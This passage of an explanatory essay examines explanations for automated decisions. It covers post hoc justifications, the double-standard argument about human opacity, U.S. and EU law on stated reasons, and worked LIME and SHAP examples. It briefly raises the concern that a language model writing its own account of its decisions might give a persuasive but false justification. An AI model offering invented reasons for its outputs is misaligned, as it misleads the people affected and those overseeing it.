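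Users may also have to choose between a more accurate system and one that gives reasons. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. Critics of Justifiable AI would say that a user should follow A when the two disagree. Defenders reply that it depends on B's reasons, because B may have found decisive evidence that this is one of the 1% of cases A gets wrong. For example, B's reasons might include a test result showing that the patient is allergic to the drug A recommends.

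The reply is correct, but some arithmetic shows how much it asks of the user. Suppose both systems answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A is right** | 792 | 198 |
| **A is wrong** | 8 | 2 |

They disagree on 206 questions, and A is right about 198 of them. A user might find B's argument convincing in 90% of the cases where B is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. When the systems disagree, she would then side with B correctly about 7 times and incorrectly about 59 times. Her accuracy would be about 94%, compared with 99% if she always followed A. To beat A, she would have to reject more than 96% of B's bad arguments while still accepting 90% of its good ones. Evidence as clear as an allergy test might make that possible, but most arguments about loans or parole are much less clear.

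Defenders of after-the-fact justification know that people fall for bad arguments. One of their three replies is that a genuine justification supports a decision whether or not people can tell it from a bogus one. This is true, but an applicant who receives a justification still has to decide whether to accept it.

They also say that giving reasons needn't make a system less reliable, since a system could be right 99% of the time and still give reasons. Such a system would clearly be better than B. But it would make only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so overruling it would be risky. A user who caught 8 of the 10 mistakes but wrongly rejected 2% of the 990 correct answers would lose about 20 correct answers to gain 8.

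Their last reply is that people are even worse at producing sound justifications themselves than at finding errors in other people's. Everyone has blind spots, which is why scientists have peer review. This is a good reason for Susan to read the second model's argument, since she had a blind spot about food. But peer review works partly because scientists don't write a paper in favour of every possible result, whereas the second model argues for whatever recommendation it is given. One way to make up for this would be to have it argue for the opposite recommendation too, and show the user both arguments. If they looked equally good, she would know not to put much weight on either.

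Unequal treatment is especially hard to detect when justifications are reviewed one at a time. In another of the defenders' examples, a black box turns down Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and the second model's justification is that his score is below 720. A bank could reasonably require a score of either 720 or 660, but the black box in effect uses the 660 cutoff for similar white applicants. A loan officer who sees each case separately will find every justification acceptable.

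Auditors can check whether the justifications are consistent with each other without opening the black box, as the defenders say, but such an audit could still miss the bias. The second model might produce one letter citing Sam's credit score and another citing the steady job of a white applicant with the same score, and the two letters wouldn't contradict each other. Auditors would do better to ignore the letters and compare how often the bank refuses otherwise similar Black and white applicants who score 680.

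### Are people any more transparent?

Someone who prefers black boxes could accept all these criticisms and reply that human decisions are no better. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises and a conclusion:

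1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the concern is a mistake.

The evidence for the first premise comes from psychology. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, a phenomenon psychologists call choice blindness. Since those reasons can't have produced the choice, the participants must have made them up afterwards, much as a post hoc method infers a rationale for a black box.

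People also seem to expect less explanation from each other than from machines. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions, and so see less need for judges, recruiters and doctors to explain themselves (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli develops the argument into a standard for machines. A machine that takes over a person's job should presumably meet the same requirements as the person, unless there is a special reason to ask for more. When a town council bans tall buildings, people want to hear the two or three considerations that decided the vote, such as the need to protect local parks. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Similarly, Zerilli thinks a short account of a model's "beliefs" and "goals" is often enough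 for an expert to assess its decision, even if nothing inside the model literally corresponds to them.

This standard is stricter than it sounds, because Zerilli also requires the account to predict what the model will do. Suppose a parole model is said to rate prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Then an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 should be rated low-risk, and anyone can check whether he is. A short account can also expose a bad decision. If it shows that a model gave someone a high risk score because he is Hispanic and his brother has a conviction for union picketing, he has the basis of a legal challenge. Zerilli's shallow explanations can therefore reveal that a decision rested on something it shouldn't have, which Babic and colleagues' justifications can't do.

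It is less clear how accurate the predictions have to be. Zerilli says they should be at least as accurate as the ones people can make from human explanations, but admits that nobody may be able to measure this. Zerilli also sees no reason to expect machines to do worse, in part because the systems in question are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is fair for a network that only predicts reoffending, but it doesn't automatically extend to a language model that writes its own account of its decisions.

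### Whether a stated reason binds anyone

Peters rejects the first premise. When people give a reason for a decision, they describe their own minds and also commit themselves to acting on that reason in future. Other people criticise them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter tells a candidate that she turned him down for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less. People will accuse her of inconsistency, rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as important, even if it had little to do with her original decision.

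Later choice-blindness experiments support this. When Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them into thinking they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended a position they hadn't taken. A week later, their attitudes still differed from their original ratings, especially if they had given reasons.

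These results are good evidence that giving reasons affects later behaviour, but they are of limited help to the candidate. As Peters acknowledges, a commitment can't change what caused a past decision. The reason the candidate heard may still have been invented, although he and later candidates can hold the recruiter to the standard it sets.

People may also commit to a bad reason. The participants in these experiments stuck to preferences that the experimenters had planted. A recruiter who makes up a silly reason and then follows it will be more predictable, but she will also keep repeating the same mistake.

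Peters argues less convincingly that, because accusations of inconsistency are rare, people must usually live up to their stated reasons. In hiring, such accusations could be rare simply because candidates don't see each other's applications.

Peters's main example for machines is a black box that predicts reoffending from a prisoner's ethnicity, while a separate explanation system cites age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will predict many of the outputs correctly. But the explanation is false, and it will stay false until a programmer notices, because the explanation system has no effect on the black box. A person who cited age would be under some pressure to base the next decision on age. Peters thinks developers have little reason to build in a similar effect, because forcing the black box to follow its simple explanations would make it less accurate.

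Peters therefore warns about explanation systems that give reasons the way a doctor or judge would. People are used to reasons that commit the speaker to something, so they may trust the machine's reasons more than they should.

The argument applies best to a black box with a separate explanation system. It doesn't apply to an interpretable model, such as a points table, because the reasons given for a decision are the rules that produced it. Unless the bank changes the table, applicants with the same income and missed payment will get the same score, a consistency few loan officers match.

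Peters also sets aside combinations of people and machines, although most banks and hospitals use both. A bank can adopt an explanation as its policy. If it tells applicants that they need a credit score of 700, it can instruct staff to overrule the black box whenever the system rejects someone with 705 for having too low a score.

Defenders of Justifiable AI rely on a similar idea in their example of a loan officer who consistently applies a minimum credit score of 700. It later emerges that the black box was using 710 for Indian applicants, but none of them scored between 700 and 710, so the difference never affected anyone. The defenders consider the bank's procedure fair because the officer would have noticed a refusal at 705 and could have overruled it. This is plausible if she checks the scores. If she approves 200 refusals a day without reading them, the stated minimum has no more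 influence on the bank's decisions than Peters's explanation system has on the black box.

Language models are a more complicated case, because the same model can make a decision and give the reason for it. It generates text based on earlier text, so a reason it has stated can affect what it writes later in the same conversation. But a bank would probably start a new conversation for the next applicant. The model would then be more like a new temporary worker than like Peters's recruiter, because it would have no record of the reason unless the bank had saved it and included it in the new instructions. Even then, the bank would have to test whether the model followed it.

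The second premise of the double-standard argument is doubtful even if people and machines are equally opaque. Hill rejects it, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. One problem is that equal opacity could just as well be a reason to expect more from people. Another is that a bank may use one model for every application, so a hidden flaw affects all its customers, whereas one loan officer's prejudices affect only the people she deals with.

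A model is much easier to test than a person. A bank can run a model on 1,000 versions of the same loan application in an afternoon, changing one detail each time. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the earlier versions. The bank therefore has less excuse for giving reasons for a model's decision without checking them.

Checking a reason against real decisions is even easier. If the bank told Sam that he needed a credit score of 720, it can look up the last 100 applicants who scored between 680 and 719. If it lent to 40 of them, the reason it gave Sam was false or at least incomplete, whether a person or a machine came up with it.

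## What the law requires a decision-maker to say

A bank can check its stated reasons against its own records, but it has little incentive to look for a result that would embarrass it. Legal duties to give reasons put some outside pressure on it. A court can't properly review a decision without knowing what it was based on, and without that knowledge the person affected can challenge it only by guessing what went wrong. An official who has to write down a reason also has less room to act on a whim or a grudge, because other people can compare the reason with the law and with the office's earlier decisions.

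An invented reason defeats most of the purpose of requiring reasons, because a court may uphold it while the real reason goes unreviewed, and the person affected can waste an appeal on rebutting it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also recognised, in a 2022 case that Górski cites, that if nobody can trace why a program reached its result, the person concerned may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

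### American agencies and reasons found later

American administrative law has its own doctrine on after-the-fact justification, which goes back to SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943). A utility company needed approval to reorganise from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. While the SEC was considering the plans, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock. The SEC refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It found no fraud, but believed that courts had long forbidden people in a position of trust to profit in this way.

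The Supreme Court found no such rule in the earlier cases. The SEC also defended its order on another ground, its experience of how managers can abuse a reorganisation. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC hadn't based the order on it, so the order couldn't stand.

Under the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If judges supplied a better reason, they would be making a decision that Congress had entrusted to the agency. The agency can still reach the same outcome when it reconsiders. In Chenery itself, the SEC refused the managers a second time, citing its experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

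The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in DHS v. Regents of the University of California (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its memo relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was illegal. A lower court found this explanation inadequate. Nine months after the original decision, a new head of the department, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memo that added policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, refused to consider the new reasons.

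Roberts wrote that an agency in this position can either give a fuller account of its reasoning at the time or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedure a new decision requires. Nielsen had left the old decision in place, so she could only elaborate on the old reasons. If an agency could add new reasons without making a new decision, the people affected would have to respond to reasons that kept changing, and nobody could be confident that those reasons were more than a convenient position for a lawsuit. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, not stop the head of the department from giving her own, and he saw little point in making Nielsen issue the same reasons again.

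Kavanaugh's view is reasonable if all that matters is whether good reasons for ending DACA existed. But a department that has already acted, and is defending its decision in several courts, will tend to look for reasons that support the decision rather than reconsider it.

Chenery binds federal agencies, not banks, but if the same rule applied to a loan, the bank could explain in more detail to the woman who scored 30 how her income and missed payment counted against her. If it later noticed that she had also changed jobs three times in a year, it couldn't add that to its reasons for refusing her without reopening her application and deciding again. Under Roberts's distinction, an explanation of a black box is a fuller account of the original reasons if it correctly describes what produced her score, and a new reason for an old decision if it doesn't.

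The rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it made the decision, but it doesn't ensure that those were the real reasons. American courts normally accept the reasons in the agency's record without investigating officials' motives. The Supreme Court made an exception in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). The Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question well before anyone mentioned that Act, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived. To establish this, a group of states had to sue and obtain internal emails and sworn testimony. A refused loan applicant is unlikely to have access to such evidence.

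### The argument over a European right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation must at least let the person get a human involved, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

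None of these provisions mentions a right to an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed that the GDPR created such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it didn't, since the legislators had left explanation out of the binding articles. Their scheme of ex ante and ex post explanations came out of this dispute.

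Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both sides had neglected Article 15(1)(h). Information about the logic has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it, who probably has no technical training. They proposed to test the information by what it enables her to do. For example, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim.

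They accepted that explanations have a value of their own, since people don't want to be subject to decisions that nobody explains to them. But that value doesn't help a court decide how much explanation is enough, and they feared that a vague interest in autonomy would lose out to a concrete one such as trade secrecy. They also opposed a fixed rule that every explanation must list the main factors, because a company might find another useful way to explain a neural network. A company that couldn't explain its network in any way that met the law's requirements couldn't lawfully use it.

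Moerel and Storm (2018) point out in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* that the preamble may help to interpret an article, provided the two don't contradict each other. They also note that Article 22 lists the safeguards an organisation must provide "at least", which leaves room for others. This seems the better reading, and the CJEU later came to a similar conclusion.

### Who makes the decision when a bank buys a score

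SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. It argued that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply to its scoring because the lenders made the decisions. In the case that reached the CJEU, a lender had turned down an applicant after getting information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

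The CJEU ruled against the credit bureau SCHUFA in December 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. Under a narrower reading, only the lender would have owed people an explanation, and it would not have known how the bureau calculated the score.

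A decision can still fall outside Article 22 if a person takes a real part in it. If the loan officer reads the applicant's file and often departs from the score, the decision isn't solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to information about the logic. Under draft guidelines from the European data protection authorities, which Selbst and Powles quote, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the oversight must be more than a token gesture. An applicant can't easily tell from a refusal letter whether the review met this standard.

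### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't let her understand how it had reached her score.

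CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
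- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

She had good reason to want a check. The agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, but the phone company had refused her a contract because an assessment rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The agency had apparently explained a different decision from the one the phone company acted on.

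The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation that covers both how the mechanism works and the result in their case. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, however complex the model is. A complex formula on its own is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The CJEU's main argument was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons that led to it.

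The word "actually" seems to rule out a justification written without regard to what produced the score, however good its reasons are. A second model that defends a black box's recommendations, as in the Justifiable AI design, would not satisfy this duty by itself. It is less clear whether a post hoc approximation would, because the CJEU didn't consider how closely an approximation has to match the model. A lender that can produce only a rough one can't be sure it complies.

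The CJEU added that the Viennese court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation could be quite revealing. If CK would have got the contract at another address, she would know that the agency had held her address against her, and she could ask whether that was fair. But the suggestion fits awkwardly with the main ruling, because CK could learn that she would have passed if she were five years older and still not know what other data the agency had used. The CJEU left it to the Viennese court to judge whether a counterfactual was enough in her case, so companies shouldn't assume that one always is.

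A separate right covers mistakes in the data. Article 15 first gives people access to their personal data so that they can check it, and another article lets them have mistakes corrected. The 50 loan applicants whose income a clerk had mistyped could therefore find the error without any explanation of the model, if they thought to ask for their files.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. CK might never see that list, but a judge could use it to check the agency's account. If the agency had really made a second assessment for the phone company, it would have to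 explain why the two results differed.

The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after CK had won her first case, and it didn't end the second. The court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Two newer European rights

Two later EU laws cover some decisions that people help make. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023) applies to loans and other consumer credit. Article 86 of the AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. The table compares both with the GDPR.

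| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
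| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| **Who must answer** | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |

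The directive is the easiest for a loan applicant to invoke, because it requires only that automated processing was involved. She doesn't have to show that the loan officer followed the score. Article 86 probably won't help her, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring.

Article 86 is more useful to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used a ranking system. But in describing the system's role, the employer might say only that it ranked 200 candidates and that the recruiter interviewed the top ten, without explaining why this applicant came 60th. Courts will have to settle whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the ranking.

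As adopted, the directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but that date is now less certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", which would postpone the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay implementation of the Act, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Commission proposed to postpone, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before those rules apply is likely to face a dispute about whether the right is in force.

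### Uber and SCHUFA in 2026

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. Uber has stopped these practices but has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

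The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. The second finding rests on Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Neither finding concerns the quality of any explanation a driver received after a suspension. The fine therefore gives companies a reason to involve people in decisions and to disclose how they use software, but little guidance on how to answer a suspended driver well.

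German courts have dealt more directly with the content of explanations. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held in April that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight. General information about the calculation wasn't enough, and trade secrecy was no defence. The court also held that people can claim compensation if a lack of transparency and control leaves them feeling powerless.

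On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned judgments against the credit bureau SCHUFA in four cases and sent the cases back to a court in Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but the court's reasons were less favourable to it, according to Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026).

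SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the scores it had given its customers over the previous year, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. It did not explain how it had arrived at these ratings or how much weight each one carried. The Federal Court held that SCHUFA must explain both whenever its score determines whether a company accepts or rejects a customer. SCHUFA can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.

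Consumers struggle to prove that a score decided the outcome, because they don't know how the bank used it. The Federal Court criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers on this point. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague.

The Federal Court also doubted whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Lenders don't see that score, so it may not be used to decide anything. The doubt makes legal sense, but consumers may therefore have the weakest right to an explanation of the score they know best.

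SCHUFA is replacing the scoring model at issue, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings for that reason, because they set a dangerous course for the future. The question of whether people can demand an explanation before a score harms them will arise again with any new model.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

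American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must state the principal reasons and can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

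The official commentary on Regulation B adds that a lender must give its actual reasons. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a car loan, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave her to infer that hers was too short.

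The commentary also suggests ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. With some invented figures for the woman who scored 30, the two methods give different answers:

| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
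|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| **Payment record** | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| **Time in current job** | 18 | 15 | 19 |
| **Total** | 30 | 50 | 48 |

Her largest shortfall is in income, at 12 points, if the lender compares her with applicants who narrowly passed. If it compares her with all applicants, her largest shortfall is in her payment record, also at 12 points, and she is only 5 points behind on income. The commentary accepts both methods, so the main reason for a refusal depends partly on the comparison group, even when the scorecard is readable and the lender is honest.

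The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained in two circulars how the duty applies to more complex models. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too opaque to yield specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the sample form in Regulation B. For example, if an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought the two were related.

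The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and its official commentary stayed in place, so lenders still have to give the actual principal reasons. The withdrawal removed the regulator's stated view that a model's opacity doesn't excuse a lender from giving them, though a court could easily reach the same view from the text.

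### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and health care. Its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

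A company that refuses someone with the help of such software will have 30 days to send a notice. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the notice must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The 2024 law would also have required the reasons for the decision. A company might comply by writing that a scoring system rated the application and that the rating contributed to the refusal, unless the attorney general's rules, due by January 2027, require more.

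Developers don't have to disclose trade secrets either, as Finnegan, another law firm, points out. A bank that buys its scoring system may therefore not know enough to give reasons even if it wants to. (For loans, the federal duty to state principal reasons still applies.)

The new law is stronger on remedies. People can ask to see the personal data the software used, have factual errors corrected and request a meaningful human review. If a bank has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, she needs those rights more than an explanation of the model. But she can't sue under the Act if the bank ignores her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can.

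### Does a technical explanation only look like compliance?

A company can fulfil duties like these with an answer that is useless to the person who gets it. Górski thinks that this is what usually happens when companies rely on technical explanations, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". The argument goes as follows:

1. Developers created technical explanation methods to meet their own needs.
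2. Consumers need knowledge that they can act on to protect their interests.
3. The raw output of these methods doesn't give them that knowledge, and neither does a statement that the company used AI.

Górski concludes that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification like the one a court gives. The wording of the Consumer Credit Directive offers some support, because it requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. So do guidelines in which the European data protection authorities tell companies to say why they consider the data relevant. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automated processing.

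Some court rulings also support the complaint. An appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the overall weights in its system, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An applicant can't learn from overall weights what counted in her own case.

However, Górski doesn't discuss *Dun & Bradstreet*, a judgment that makes such rulings hard to defend. Under that judgment, a company that sends a customer a formula she can't understand has not complied, even formally. Part of the problem may therefore be poor enforcement rather than technical explanation as such. But better enforcement wouldn't answer the whole complaint, because an applicant can understand exactly how her missed payment lowered her score and still not know why the bank should refuse people for one missed payment.

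A legal justification can also give reasons that were not the basis for the decision. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a well-argued letter, citing all the relevant law, about the score it had disclosed to her. The letter would still have been about the wrong score, because she needed to know what the agency had told the phone company. A judge has to give reasons for the ruling she is making, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if those reasons are bad. A bank that writes its justification after a complaint is closer to DHS's position in 2018 than to the judge's.

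Górski also suggests that language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. This would make it easy to give every applicant a readable letter, but also to produce a convincing letter for a bad decision. The bank would therefore need some way to check each letter against what its model had done.

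The GDPR may already contain a duty to justify decisions, but it works differently from the one Górski proposes. Moerel and Storm derive it from the principle of accountability, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. This includes being able to show that the patterns its algorithm relies on are meaningful, unbiased and a legitimate basis for decisions. In their example, a company explains that an algorithm decided against someone because he belongs to an ethnic minority. He contests the decision as discriminatory, and the company has to justify the rule or stop using it. If the company had sent him a justification that left out his ethnicity, he would not have known there was anything to contest.

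## How explanations are computed from a model's behaviour

A bank can't look up why its black-box model gave an applicant a score of 30, but it can rerun the model on altered versions of her application and see how the score changes. The best-known post hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, all use the results of reruns like these.

Suppose the bank takes the application of the woman who scored 30 and replaces her low income, her missed payment or both with the average applicant's values. (For simplicity, the average applicant has never missed a payment.) The black box gives these scores:

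| Income | Payment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 60 |
| Low | Average | 50 |
| Average | One missed payment | 55 |
| Low | One missed payment | 30 |

Her low income alone would have reduced her score by 10 points and her missed payment alone by 5, and in either case she would still have reached the bank's threshold of 50. Together they reduced it by 30, because the black box subtracts another 15 points when an applicant has both problems. The methods differ mainly in how they account for those 15 points.

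### Fitting a simple formula

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs the application, access to the black box, and a way to measure how much two applications differ. It has four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the application by changing randomly chosen features.
2. Run the black box on each version and record the score.
3. Give each version a weight, which is smaller the more the version differs from the original.
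4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores, using only a few features.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's score for an altered version z, g(z) is the simple formula's score for it, and π(z) is the weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as using too many features. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original application and σ is a width the user picks. If σ is small, only versions very similar to the original get much weight.

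The loan example has only four versions, so LIME can use them all. Suppose the user picks a width at which a version with one change counts a quarter as much as the original, and the version with two changes counts a sixteenth as much. The best-fitting formula then starts at 69.6 and subtracts 22 for low income and 17 for a missed payment. It gives the applicant 30.6, close to her real score.

The formula is less accurate for other applications. It gives the average applicant 69.6 instead of 60. It also implies that without the missed payment the woman would have scored 47.6 and still been refused, when the black box would have given her 50, enough to get the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for local fidelity, meaning that the formula should match the black box close to the case being explained. They warn that even this may be impossible if the black box is highly non-linear around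 that case, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

The width also affects the answer. If all four versions count equally, the deductions fall to 17.5 and 12.5. Babic and Cohen (2023) point out in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that mathematics alone can't settle choices like this one.

A rough formula can still be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the program was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages that contained "Posting" were in the atheism group. That pattern was unlikely to hold elsewhere, so the 94% was a misleading guide to how well the program would classify other messages.

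### Sharing out the points

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. In SHAP, the features take the place of the partners, and the rule divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, here the average applicant's score of 60.

To find a feature's share, start from the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the score changes when that feature's turn comes. The change depends on the order. Switching to her income first takes the score from 60 to 50, but switching to it after her payment record takes the score from 55 to 30. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

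φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include feature i. |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so each difference gets a weight of one half:

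- Income: ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (30 − 55) = −17.5
- Missed payment: ½ × (55 − 60) + ½ × (30 − 50) = −12.5

The shares add up to −30, the change from 60 to 30. Each feature's share is the points it takes off on its own plus half of the extra 15. The even split is a convention for dividing the effect, and nothing in the black box corresponds to it.

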